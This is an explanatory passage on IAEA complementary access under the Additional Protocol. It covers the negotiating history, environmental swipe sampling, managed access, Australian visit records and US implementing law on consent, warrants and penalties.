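Suppose satellite pictures and purchasing records suggest that a warehouse missing from the state's declaration contains gas centrifuges. The IAEA asks the government to explain. If the answer is unconvincing, the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice and sends inspectors to collect environmental samples. They may swipe surfaces and sample air, water, soil and vegetation, both at the warehouse and in its immediate vicinity. Laboratories analyse the samples, and the IAEA must tell the state the results within 30 days of establishing them.

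If the results do not settle the question, inspectors may look around the warehouse and use radiation detectors. Inspectors who take swipes indoors will see part of the building on their first visit, but Article 6 does not yet entitle them to tour it.

This procedure works best when the suspected activity involves nuclear material. A hidden enrichment plant that has processed uranium is likely to leave particles that a laboratory can identify. A workshop that only machines centrifuge rotors, like the Iraqi workshops described earlier, may leave none. A clean sample would not show whether the workshop made rotors, so the IAEA could argue that its question was unresolved and ask to look around. Article 6 does not specify who decides whether the samples have resolved the question. But the negotiators let the Secretariat decide whether a question existed, which suggests that it should also decide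 whether the question has been resolved.

Inspectors have an automatic right to read production and shipping records at a reported manufacturer, but not at an unreported location. They therefore have fewer rights at a rotor factory that a state has illegally left off its declaration than at one that has been reported.

The rules on new techniques also favour the state at unreported locations. Article 6 allows "other objective measures" besides the methods it names. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted the IAEA to obtain a state's consent before using any such measure at these locations. Slovakia worried that unfamiliar equipment might harm people, property or the environment. Germany preferred to leave the decision to the Board, because it did not want inspectors using a technique in some countries but not in others. The United States wanted to require neither the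 state's consent nor a Board decision.

The committee adopted Germany's solution for reported places, where the Secretariat must show that a technique is feasible, consult the state and have the Board review it without objection. The committee also followed Germany's suggestion for unreported places, where the state must agree to the technique. At the places where the IAEA may have most reason for suspicion, a government can therefore veto any technique other than visual observation, sampling and radiation detection.

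These limits apply only to complementary access. The IAEA can still request a special inspection of the same warehouse, though special inspections are confrontational.

### Why a state may offer something else

The negotiators knew that Article 5.c could lead inspectors to places with no nuclear work and perhaps no commercial activity. Governments have wide powers over nuclear plants, but in most countries people can expect more privacy where the state regulates less. Some governments doubted that they could promise access to private premises they had no legal power to enter.

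The Secretariat anticipated this problem in its first draft, which required a state to give "the greatest degree of access" to unreported locations, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. The second draft applied the same qualification to all places without nuclear material.

Many of the states that wanted strong access rights disliked this wording. Australia argued that a government could not sign a treaty and then avoid its duties by citing conditions at home. The Netherlands, the United States, France, Turkey, New Zealand and Greece agreed. Germany insisted that the protocol protect individual rights, particularly constitutional ones. Spain accepted that international law prevailed over domestic law, but it considered the draft unacceptable because parts of it conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. Spain, with Japan's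 support, wanted a strict duty for installations under state control and a duty of best efforts for the rest.

By then the Secretariat also had doubts about mentioning constitutions. It suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide alternatives. Britain argued that this could satisfy the worried governments without mentioning constitutions. The chairman's next draft required a state that could not give access to take "all possible measures" to satisfy the IAEA in other ways. Germany asked for "every reasonable effort" instead. Australia preferred the chairman's version, but the United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted Germany's wording because they thought it carried considerable legal weight.

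Germany also tried to add the constitutional qualification to access at every location, including those with nuclear material. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the proposal, but many more states opposed it. The committee also rejected Egypt's proposal that the preamble mention constitutional obligations and the demands of sovereignty. On this subject, the preamble contains only a reminder that the IAEA must respect "the rights of individuals".

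Under the final text, a government whose own laws prevent it from opening a private building must still try to satisfy the IAEA's requirements in another way, without delay. For instance, it might arrange for samples to be taken from the land next door or supply documents that explain a suspicious purchase.

The protocol does not define "unable", so a government whose courts have forbidden entry and a government that is hiding a laboratory can both claim to be unable to give access, and the IAEA may struggle to tell the difference. The alternatives may also be much less informative than a visit. For example, soil from outside a well-sealed building might contain no trace of what happens inside.

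Some states might not have joined the protocol if the rule had been stricter. Spain had called the draft unacceptable, and Germany and Japan had similar concerns. Their objections seem to have come more from a real legal difficulty than from an attempt to hide anything, but any state can use the resulting exception.

### Is this "anytime, anywhere" inspection?

On a first visit to an undeclared facility, Article 6 of the protocol entitles inspectors only to take samples. People sometimes describe the protocol more broadly, as a right to inspect "anytime, anywhere". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit organisation, comes closer to the text when it describes access to "any facility, declared or not, on short notice" to investigate suspicious nuclear activity, but this still suggests that inspectors could walk through the facility on that first visit.

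The IAEA may ask to go essentially anywhere in a state without nuclear weapons. Article 5.c contains no exception for military bases or private homes. Its access is more limited in the nuclear-weapon states, which chose for themselves which measures to accept. When the Board approved the model text in 1997, Russia and China offered to apply parts of it, but not complementary access. The United States did offer complementary access, but according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, it alone decides which places to close to inspectors on national security grounds.

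The IAEA must normally give a day's notice before visiting any location, including a nuclear site, and its inspectors must arrive during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If they are already on a site for an inspection, they must normally give two hours' notice before seeing another part of it. The IAEA also needs a reason to visit a location the state has not reported, and a state that is unable to provide access may offer an alternative. "Anytime" is therefore an inaccurate description of the IAEA's right of access in every state, though a state can waive these limits because Article 8 allows it to offer more access than the protocol requires.

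### Sampling over a wide area

Inspectors can use location-specific sampling only when the IAEA can name a location. Wide-area sampling could help when the IAEA suspects hidden work but does not know where to look. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at places across a region, and the results might show that somebody there was enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Article 9 provides for this, but the IAEA may not ask for access until the Board has approved both the technique and the procedures for using it, and the IAEA has consulted the state.

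The Secretariat's draft of May 1996 had allowed both kinds of sampling at undeclared locations. Mexico thought the wide-area proposal was excessive and wanted the IAEA to use the technique only once there was full confidence in its effectiveness, and only where it would save the states concerned money. China wanted to leave it out because nobody had established that it worked, and because it raised questions of cost, security and confidentiality. European governments were also concerned that a trace found in one country might have come from another, because their countries are close together, their rivers cross borders and some have much more nuclear industry than others.

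In January 1997 Germany proposed a separate article that would keep the technique available but require the Board to approve it before use. Belgium questioned whether a binding treaty should contain a measure whose implications were still unknown. The United States replied that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the Secretariat pointed out that the IAEA could adopt the technique later without amending the protocol. Belgium then secured the requirement to consult the state.

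Belgium, Spain and Germany also wanted the article to require proof that the technique was feasible and cost-effective. The United States opposed this and Germany gave way, but Rosenthal and colleagues expect the Board to consider both points anyway. The procedures are also unsettled. Japan wanted them to be very detailed, including how the IAEA and the state would choose the sampling points. Australia suggested applying the usual rules on working hours and escorts.

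Once the Board approves the technique, an individual state cannot veto it. A state that cannot give access to a sampling point must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at alternative locations. But in 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues still described a wide-area proposal to the Board as a future step. Without the Board's approval, the IAEA must identify a particular place before it can ask to take a sample.

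## What happens when inspectors visit a company or university?

On a typical complementary access visit, inspectors meet the owner's staff, tour the rooms named in their notice, ask questions and wipe a few surfaces with cotton cloth. The IAEA reaches a conclusion after they leave, once it has analysed what they gathered. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes the procedure, using examples from national authorities in unnamed countries.

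### Before the visit

The IAEA normally sends its written notice to the national authority, which then contacts the owner. In one country with a large nuclear industry, a communications centre receives the notice at any hour, confirms receipt and sets up a conference call with the responsible officials, one of whom then phones the location. The country's authority requires every declared location to name a contact and a substitute in advance. An undeclared location may have no contact, so officials might first have to find out who runs the building.

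The official sends the contact a copy of the notice, including the inspectors' names, and the two of them go through what the state has declared about the place. They discuss who can unlock the rooms, what else is happening there that day, which safety equipment visitors will need and whether the owner wants to shield anything. One facility asks for each inspector's height, weight, shoe size and head size, presumably to have protective clothing ready.

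A day is usually enough time for these arrangements, but not everywhere. One uranium mine is more than 100 kilometres from the nearest town, and inspectors need a chartered plane and four-wheel-drive vehicles to reach it, so the IAEA typically gives longer notice. In another country, the IAEA sent notice of a visit to a closed nuclear power plant late in the working day, when all the staff had gone home. The two sides agreed that future notices for such places would arrive early in the day. The guide also mentions former nuclear facilities that now house ordinary businesses, such as an electronics manufacturer, where staff may never have seen a radiation detector or heard of the IAEA.

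Australia's national regulator offers organisations that hold nuclear permits a preliminary visit with a practice inspection, according to *What to Expect During an IAEA Inspection*, a presentation for those organisations (Nolan, Evans and Robertson, 2023). This is easier to arrange before a scheduled stocktake of nuclear material than before a visit at 24 hours' notice. In the country with the communications centre, officials try to arrive an hour and a half to two hours before the inspectors, so they can walk round with the owner and agree what to cover or switch off.

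### During the visit

Officials and staff meet the inspectors at the entrance and check their credentials against the notice. At an opening meeting, they discuss the purpose of the visit, the safety rules, the use of cameras and the order in which the inspectors will see the rooms. The owner may briefly describe the organisation's work, though the guide advises leaving out promotional material. Staff hand over a site map and other documents, each marked and numbered so that staff can account for it later.

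Staff and officials then escort the inspectors to the areas named in the notice. Nolan and colleagues list environmental sampling, inspection of equipment and discussions with researchers as the main activities. At a university laser laboratory, for example, inspectors might check whether the equipment fits the project the state declared, and ask researchers what they use it for. They may also take photographs. The Secretariat told governments during the negotiations that "visual observation" might include photography.

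Inspectors can use a handheld detector to identify radioactive material from the energies of its gamma rays. Nolan and colleagues describe the device as quick and easy to use, with yes-or-no results. It can identify a heavy metal block as depleted uranium, for instance, but it is not sensitive enough to find a few specks of uranium dust.

Some instruments identify materials that are not radioactive. In X-ray fluorescence, a beam makes a sample give off X-rays that reveal its chemical elements. Raman spectroscopy identifies a substance from the way it scatters laser light. These techniques could help inspectors tell whether a metal tube is made of an alloy suitable for centrifuges.

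At a reported manufacturer, inspectors may also compare production and shipping records with what they see. If a firm's records show that it made 500 centrifuge rotor tubes and shipped 450, the inspectors would want to find the other 50 in the storeroom or see evidence that the firm had scrapped them. Records are useful here because the tubes contain no uranium that a detector could find.

At a nuclear research centre, inspectors walked round with the state's declaration and a satellite image that seemed to show structures missing from the site. Some of these discrepancies had simple explanations, such as a shed that had since been demolished and the shadow of a tree. The inspectors and the site's representative also agreed on improvements to the declaration.

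Inspectors sometimes ask for something their notice did not mention. Under one country's procedure, they can negotiate this case by case with the owner and the national official. The parties then hold a closing meeting to list unanswered questions and follow-up tasks. Staff collect the numbered documents or formally release them to the inspectors, and check the photographs for commercial secrets. The owner and the national authority may keep copies of the photographs, while the IAEA takes the originals to Vienna or leaves them at the location under seal.

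In the same country, the owner then writes a report for the national authority. It records who took part, which places they visited, what equipment they used, what samples they took, and any difficulties.

### What a cotton swipe can reveal

People who process uranium almost always release some of it. Cutting and grinding produce dust. When uranium hexafluoride, the gas in most enrichment plants, leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles. Many of these particles are about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. They settle in places that cleaners may miss, such as ventilation grates and the tops of filing cabinets.

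Small particles are also hard to remove from surfaces that people do clean. The force holding a particle to a surface is roughly proportional to the particle's diameter, but the particle's weight is proportional to the cube of its diameter. A very small particle therefore sticks much more firmly for its weight than a grain of sand. There may also be too many particles to remove completely. One gram of uranium dioxide would make about 170 billion spheres one micrometre across, so a cleaner who removed 99.999 per cent would leave about 1.7 million.

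Inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth and seal the cloth in a plastic bag. A uranium particle one micrometre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. A laboratory can count the isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which separates them in a magnetic field, as Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment plants did.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Fuel for ordinary power reactors typically contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium more than 90 per cent. A uranium particle at 4 per cent must therefore have come from enriched material, even if the building contains no enrichment equipment when inspectors arrive. A particle with less than the natural share is depleted uranium, a waste product of enrichment. Its presence may be innocent, because hospitals and industrial firms use depleted uranium as radiation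 shielding. Laboratories also look for uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor. Its presence shows that at least some of the uranium was irradiated.

Laboratories can analyse a whole swipe cloth at once or examine individual particles, and the choice matters when the cloth holds both ordinary uranium and something suspicious. If it held 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 per cent, the average would be about 0.8 per cent uranium-235, which might suggest only slightly enriched material. Analysing the particles individually would reveal the highly enriched one.

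The method is so sensitive that a speck on an inspector's sleeve from a nuclear plant visited the week before could spoil a sample. Technicians therefore pack the sampling kits in clean rooms, and inspectors use fresh gloves and sealed bags. Laboratories test blank cloths to check for contamination in their own equipment. Inspectors typically take several swipes from the same place and leave one at the facility. Some national authorities also keep one in case they need to investigate a disputed result.

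These precautions cannot rule out contamination that was already in the building when inspectors arrived. Second-hand equipment may carry uranium from another factory or country. An unexpected particle therefore usually leads the IAEA to investigate. It asks the state where the equipment came from and may take more samples.

Analysing the swipe samples can take months. Each swipe is first checked for radioactivity. Inspectors can carry most low-activity samples back to Vienna, but more radioactive ones need special packaging and perhaps a licensed shipper. The IAEA then sends samples under code numbers to laboratories in several countries, including one at the University of Western Australia.

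Analysing and evaluating samples can take months. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Annual Report 2023–24*, on 16 January 2024 the IAEA was still waiting for the results or evaluation of samples from a private company it had visited 70 days earlier. It was also waiting for the results or evaluation of samples from the country's main nuclear research centre, where the last complementary access of 2023 had taken place 139 days earlier. The protocol's 30-day deadline for reporting results does not cover this laboratory work.

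### How owners can protect secrets

Article 7 of the protocol allows managed access to prevent the spread of information that could help someone build a weapon, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. A state may indicate in its declaration where it expects to need managed access, and the IAEA asks it to explain why.

The protocol lists no particular measures, but the IAEA guide gives examples. An owner can cover equipment, turn off computer screens or stop a process while inspectors are in the room. Staff can agree a route that avoids dangerous radiation or keeps a confidential machine out of sight. At one location, security staff accompanied the inspectors and helped them take the photographs they needed without showing sensitive areas. The two sides then reviewed the photographs together.

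The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the nuclear negotiators borrowed several ideas, has a more specific list. It includes removing sensitive papers from offices and letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings when they cannot see them all. The inspectors need to make this choice because an owner could otherwise direct them to buildings where there is nothing to find.

Managed access must still allow the IAEA to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, which includes answering the question that led to the visit. If inspectors want to know whether a laser is suitable for separating uranium, the owner might cover a screen showing a customer's data, provided the inspectors can examine the laser and take swipe samples from nearby surfaces. Covering the whole machine and forbidding samples would probably leave them without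 an answer. In one country's procedure, the national official must check that any restriction is justified and consistent with the state's declaration. If a room is too dangerous to enter, the official and the inspectors look for an alternative.

The IAEA must also keep what it learns confidential. Article 15 requires a strict system to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, with rules on handling information, terms of employment for staff and procedures for suspected breaches. The IAEA's Board approves the system and reviews it periodically. The code numbers on environmental samples also protect confidentiality, because laboratory staff do not need to know which company or country a sample came from.

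### Owners' objections

Trade secrets are the main concern the IAEA guide mentions for private firms without government funding or regulation. The guide advises national authorities to explain the purpose and limits of a visit beforehand. In exceptional cases, an authority may need police help to arrange access, depending on its powers under national law.

A company may reasonably still worry despite the safeguards. An inspector can learn something from the size or layout of a machine even when a cover hides the details. The IAEA owes its duty of confidentiality to the state, and its legal immunities would make it hard for a company to sue over a leak. Managed access therefore protects a company better than a promise of confidentiality does, because it can keep the most valuable information from leaving the building.

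Visits also take staff away from their work. The owner has to provide escorts, safety briefings and records, and may have to halt production. On large sites, staff may also need to contact other companies that control some of the buildings. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA and a member state each pay their own expenses. The IAEA reimburses a state or company for extraordinary costs only if it agreed to beforehand, but it pays for additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request.

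The burden is small for most organisations because visits are rare. According to Nolan and colleagues, Australia's universities and its national science agency, CSIRO, together usually receive about one complementary access visit a year. Mines together receive about one, and other places with small amounts of nuclear material receive one at most. The research centre at Lucas Heights, which has a reactor, receives several. However, there is little public evidence on what a visit costs a particular company.

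### Visits in Australia

Inspectors made their first complementary access visit in Australia on 23 June 1999, according to ASNO. More recent visits are the best documented. ASNO's *Annual Report 2022–23* and the following year's report give each visit's date, place and legal reason, and the later report also shows when the IAEA sent its written statement. The table leaves out mines, the Lucas Heights research centre and a naval base.

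| Date | Organisation | Reason for visit | Days until written statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | University of Melbourne | To check for undeclared material or activities | 86 |
| 15 June 2023 | CSIRO, Floreat | As above | 20 |
| 29 August 2023 | Ubaryon, a company researching uranium enrichment | As above | 45 |
| 7 November 2023 | Unnamed private company working on laser-based systems | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 38 |
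| 10 November 2023 | Sandy Ridge PT, a company with a nuclear permit | To check for undeclared material or activities | 35 |
| 22 March 2024 | AJJA Technologies | As above | 69 |
| 10 May 2024 | Silex, a developer of laser enrichment | As above | 56 |

The reports do not give the notice period for each visit, but Nolan and colleagues say the practice in Australia is the protocol's usual notice of 24 hours or two hours.

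The IAEA could visit the University of Melbourne without first having a specific question. Many universities hold small quantities of uranium or thorium, and electron microscopists use uranium compounds to stain samples. The protocol's definition of a site includes places outside nuclear facilities where people customarily use nuclear material, so a university can fall under the stronger access rule for sites.

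The visit to the laser company in November 2023 is more unusual. The company held no permit from ASNO. The IAEA asked ASNO questions, received answers and then visited to check that the company had no undeclared nuclear material, equipment or activities. ASNO does not name the company, publish the questions or say whether the company had appeared in Australia's declaration, as a firm without a permit still might. But the case shows that the IAEA uses its power to follow up questions at private companies outside the usual licensing system, even in a country it trusts.

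In its statement on the visit, the IAEA wrote that it had carried out all its planned activities. It used the same sentence for every complementary access visit in the two calendar years covered by the later report's tables. The sentence confirms that inspectors got the access they wanted, but does not give their findings. Article 10 of the protocol gives the IAEA 60 days to issue the statement, and it took longer after four of the 12 visits.

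The IAEA reports its findings separately, in a yearly statement of conclusions. By January 2024 it had reported no signs of undeclared nuclear material or activities at the places visited in 2023, though its conclusion on the laser company still depended on sample results. It later reached its broader conclusion for Australia for that year, which covers both declared and undeclared material. This suggests that the samples raised no serious concern, although the entry for the company does not include the laboratory results.

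Inspectors also visited a naval base, HMAS Stirling, in June 2024. Australia invited them under Article 8 to examine the base before American nuclear-powered submarines arrived for maintenance. Complementary access can therefore extend to military sites, at least when the government invites the inspectors.

Australia's record shows the procedure working under favourable conditions. National officials accompanied the IAEA on every inspection in 2022–23, partly to protect sensitive information, and the country has few places to visit. ASNO's *Annual Report 2018–19* lists 13 declared research projects with government backing and no declared manufacturers of nuclear equipment that year. The dates and outcomes are therefore weak evidence of how inspectors would manage in a country with hundreds of relevant factories or a government that wanted to obstruct them.

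There is much less public information from Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* records 37 IAEA inspections at four selected nuclear facilities. The office also regulates more than 130 smaller holders of nuclear material, mainly universities, research centres and small businesses, but the report does not mention complementary access at any of them. This does not prove that no visits took place, and Britain is a poor guide to countries with the full set of obligations because it is a nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA's own examples are more informative about procedure, but they omit the countries and dates, so outsiders cannot check them against national records.

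## How can a government oblige a private owner to open the door?

A government that accepts an Additional Protocol promises the IAEA access to premises that the government may not own. A fact sheet from the US Department of Energy lists the protocol's requirements, from yearly reports to visas for inspectors, and every one falls on either the state or the IAEA. The owner of the premises, such as a manufacturer or university, has duties only if national law creates them. The government therefore needs a law that requires organisations to report, gives officials a way to bring inspectors in and punishes owners who obstruct them.

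The United States is a hard case because its constitution protects private premises from official searches. It is also unusual because it accepted the protocol voluntarily, as a nuclear-weapon state, and could exclude places that other countries must open.

### From signature to statute

The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, but it did not take effect until January 2009. The Senate consented in March 2004, with conditions about protecting secret sites. Congress then passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which the President signed in December 2006. The Act is now a chapter of the U.S. Code. In February 2008 an executive order required government departments to write the detailed rules and authorised the Secretary of Commerce to obtain warrants.

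The *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out the Commerce Department's role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the states that share its work deal with the organisations they license, and the Energy and Defense Departments deal with certain government locations. BIS is responsible for the rest of industry, including firms that make graphite or centrifuge parts and may never have needed a nuclear licence.

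BIS published draft rules in July 2008, and only one respondent commented. The final rules took effect on 31 October, and firms had until 1 December to send their first reports. The low response suggests that industry was not strongly opposed by then, although some affected firms may not have heard of the draft.

### Consent or a warrant

When the IAEA asks to visit a place in the United States, officials must give the owner or occupant written notice as soon as possible. The relevant section of the Act, *22 USC 8122* (as reproduced by OpenJurist), requires the notice to state the visit's purpose, the basis for choosing the location, the planned activities, the expected time and length, and the inspectors' names and titles. If officials cannot reach anyone, they may post the notice at the building. This could be useful at an undeclared location, where the government may not know whom to call.

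The notice also asks for consent, which the U.S. Code lets the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason". The owner of a place under BIS's authority has four hours to answer, according to the copy of the rules on the website CustomsMobile. If the owner refuses or does not reply, BIS applies for an administrative search warrant, a court order that lets officials enter premises for a regulatory purpose without suspecting a crime.

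The application goes to a federal judge, normally without the owner taking part. Officials must submit a sworn statement that the protocol is in force, that it covers the location and that the visit complies with Articles 4 and 6. They must list the areas, documents and items they want to search or seize, and say when the visit will begin and how long it should last. They must also show that the location was chosen in one of two ways:

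- There is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that information someone had to report about the location is wrong or incomplete, and that the location contains evidence of this.
- The location was selected under a reasonable general plan that uses specific neutral criteria.

If the statement covers all these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

These grounds fit some visits well. The IAEA can ask to see a uranium mine on a selective basis, without suspecting anything, and officials could justify the choice of mine with a neutral plan. If a manufacturer had reported making no rotor tubes but a foreign government had records of buying some from it, officials would have specific evidence that the report was false.

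A weaker suspicion is harder to fit into either category. Under the protocol, the IAEA needs only a question about the state's declaration to request access, and that question might come from a satellite picture or a published article. A judge might not consider this probable cause, and choosing a building because of a tip might not meet the neutral-criteria test. The IAEA may also have received the tip in confidence and be unwilling to let American officials show it to a court.

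### Why 24 hours may be too short

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for warrants. It protects businesses as well as homes, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor had refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the private part of his premises, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. But the Court also held that the government could obtain one without evidence of a violation at that business, if it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The wording of the 2006 Act closely follows this ruling.

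A 24-hour notice period is difficult because officials may have to persuade a judge within that time. Suppose the IAEA tells the US government at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that it wants to visit a graphite factory the next morning. If BIS sends the notice to the factory by 10 a.m., the owner has until 2 p.m. to reply. If the owner refuses, officials have 19 hours to prepare the sworn statement, find a judge and obtain the warrant, and most of those hours are outside the working day.

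Officials would usually have longer to prepare, because the IAEA normally asks the government for an explanation first. *Complementary access*, a BIS regulation published in the eCFR, normally gives a firm 15 days to provide the information the government needs to answer. Officials could draft a warrant application during that time, but the firm would also learn what interested the IAEA up to two weeks before any visit.

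Inspectors already visiting a nuclear site can ask to see other parts of it on two hours' notice, which leaves almost no time to go to court. In this case, the Act lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress left the courts to decide how far this exception goes. American courts have allowed some searches without warrants in closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, and there is a good case that a licensed nuclear plant belongs in this category. The case is much weaker for a graphite factory with no nuclear licence, but the two-hour rule would apply to the factory only if it were on a nuclear site.

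If a judge refused a warrant for a manufacturer or laboratory outside a nuclear site, the United States could tell the IAEA that it could not provide access, and would then have to look for an alternative. Under its rules, BIS can ask a neighbouring owner for access instead. The protocol does not allow this substitution for declared mines, so a judge's refusal there could put the United States in breach of its obligations.

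### What inspectors may not examine

The Act restricts inspectors' access to a firm's financial, sales, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, and to records kept for environmental or safety regulators. It does not restrict access to production or shipment data, and the restrictions do not apply where the protocol requires access. Under BIS's rules, the American official who leads the escorts decides whether a protected record is necessary for the visit, after hearing from the owner and consulting the other escorts. Research data are not protected if the organisation has reported them on one of two specified forms, according to the eCFR.

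Section 8121, as reproduced on OpenJurist, also bars staff of the federal environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies from taking part in visits to private premises, which addresses the fear that a nuclear visit will cause a firm trouble with other authorities. The public cannot use freedom of information law to obtain what the government learns. Inspectors also need the escorts' consent before they remove or transmit a document, photograph or sample.

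These rules protect businesses without necessarily preventing inspectors from answering their question, but the restrictions on environmental sampling are far more serious. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors may not take samples at any location unless the President has first reported to Congress a finding that the proposed sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not give the agency access to places or information of direct national security significance. The IAEA must also have given the United States enough opportunity to consult, unless the United States invited the sampling.

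Sampling does not meet the Act's requirement merely because it would set a good example to other countries or build political support for sampling abroad. A President might be able to approve a trial of a new sampling method that inspectors intended to use elsewhere, but a suspicion about an American company would rarely be enough.

### Undeclared places and national security

Under BIS's rules, the United States must provide access to locations it has declared, but it provides access to others only "as agreed to by the U.S. Government". Officials must therefore decide whether they want a visit to an undeclared building before they ask its owner for consent.

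The protocol at first allows only sampling at an undeclared location, so the sampling restrictions make such visits even less likely. The United States may invite inspectors to do more under Article 8, but without such an invitation or a presidential finding, the IAEA has almost no practical way to investigate an undeclared private building in the country.

The national security exclusion puts many other places off limits to inspectors. Under the Act, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance, or open it to inspectors. The exclusion also covers information and places associated with activities of such significance, so it can extend to a private contractor. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities outside the protocol, including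 some at places in its civil nuclear programme, and the IAEA knows and accepts this.

The United States also screens places before it declares them. It reports only unclassified activities where it expects to be able to give inspectors enough access to check its declaration. At least 60 days before submitting its first declaration or any revision, the President must send Congress a list of the places involved. He must certify that every agency with a national security interest in a place has examined it. The government has therefore decided that it can tolerate a visit to a private firm before the IAEA sees the firm's name in a declaration.

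The exclusion is also a reason to be careful with the American example, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot remove places from the protocol in this way. It may still ask for managed access to protect secrets, but it cannot pass a law forbidding environmental sampling and remain in compliance.

### What an owner risks by refusing

An owner can lawfully refuse consent, but wilfully blocking an authorised visit is illegal. The maximum civil penalty was originally $25,000 per violation, and each day of continued obstruction counts as a separate violation. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* now lists the maximum as $39,106. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that it did not rise in 2026 because the government cancelled that year's adjustments.

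A company that refused access for a whole year could owe about $14 million, which a large manufacturer might be able to afford. The other sanctions are harder to treat as a business expense. Under the U.S. Code, a person who obstructs a visit can go to prison for up to five years, and a federal court can order the owner to comply. The Code's parallel provisions on chemical weapons allow at most one year in prison but have a higher maximum civil penalty of $48,119.

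It is hard to tell how well the law works in practice. The President must tell Congress about the statements the IAEA issues after its visits, but there appears to be no public count of visits to American commercial premises, or of warrants that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sought. BIS figures from 2008 show that the IAEA had selected about 18 American facilities for inspection or monitoring since 1981, from a list that began with more than 200 eligible facilities. The IAEA made those selections under the older safeguards agreement, so they don't indicate how often inspectors use complementary access.

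### More direct powers in Britain and Australia

Other countries with strong protections for private property have adopted simpler arrangements. Britain's Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 gives IAEA inspectors a statutory right of access to places covered by the British protocol and makes it an offence to obstruct them. Officials therefore do not have to ask for the owner's consent first.

Australia, which has no nuclear weapons and applies the protocol in full, relies heavily on permits. An organisation needs a permit to hold nuclear material, and the government can make access for inspectors a condition of granting it. An owner with a permit has therefore accepted the possibility of a visit before the IAEA asks for one. This arrangement does not cover firms without a permit, but inspectors still visited one, a laser company, in November 2023.

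### Does private ownership block intrusive inspection?

The constitutional objections that Germany and Spain raised during the negotiations can be extended to any agreement that depends on searching private property. Owners have constitutional rights, and courts may take longer to rule than the notice period allows. Companies would also go to court to protect their secrets. If these obstacles could not be overcome, a government could sign a strong inspection agreement and still be unable to carry it out.

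American law is good evidence against the general form of this argument. Congress reconciled visits with the Fourth Amendment by using a type of warrant that courts had already accepted for workplace inspections. The owner's right to refuse consent may delay officials by some hours, but it does not give the owner a veto. Most of the gaps in American access come from the government's wish to protect its own nuclear secrets. Private ownership does not explain why the President must approve a cotton swipe, or why officials can decline a visit to an undeclared building whose owner would have cooperated.

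The argument is stronger when the evidence is thin and the building is private and undeclared. An American court could reasonably refuse a warrant based on an anonymous tip, and a government that wanted to help the IAEA would then have to offer something less informative than a visit. Longer notice periods would not solve this problem, because officials would lack evidence as well as time.

Choosing some places at random might make it easier to get a warrant in an American court, since a judge would probably accept a random choice more readily than an unexplained suspicion. Germany suggested random visits, but the negotiators dropped the idea at American urging.

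## How are places chosen, how often is the power used, and what has it found?

The IAEA chooses places for complementary access by comparing what a government has declared with everything else the agency knows about the country. For each country, a team of safeguards staff called the state evaluation group gathers the information, looks for inconsistencies and prepares a yearly plan of inspections and visits.

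### Finding things that do not fit

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes three kinds of information: what the state provides, what the agency learns from its own work, and other material such as open sources and "third party information". Third parties include other governments, which may pass on intelligence.

A discrepancy can appear in any of this material. One government may report exporting specialised pumps to a company that the importing government has never mentioned. Physicists may publish a paper on lasers suited to uranium although their institute has declared no such research. A satellite image may show a new building with a heavy power supply inside a research centre's fence. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the group would normally look for further evidence before requesting a visit.

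Analysts do much of this work in Vienna. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by the Director General to member states, says the analysts use trade information, satellites that often pass over the same place, and radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. Software collects items from open sources, and an analyst checks whether they are relevant. The IAEA reports that it acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images and collected 600 environmental samples in 2023.

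### Planning visits when nothing looks wrong

The group also has to decide where to look in a country that has given no cause for suspicion. It uses a state-level approach, a plan for verifying the country as a whole. The plan starts with acquisition path analysis, which sets out the ways the country could obtain enough material for a nuclear weapon.

A hypothetical country might have a power reactor, a uranium mine and a good engineering industry, but no enrichment or reprocessing plants. It could remove used fuel from the reactor and separate the plutonium in a hidden plant. Or it could divert ore from the mine, convert it and enrich it with centrifuges in a hidden plant. Cameras and seals at the reactor could reveal the removal of fuel, but the second route might avoid every place that inspectors routinely visit. To cover that route, the IAEA might use complementary access at the mine,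 at a factory that makes rotor tubes and at a laboratory that studies enrichment.

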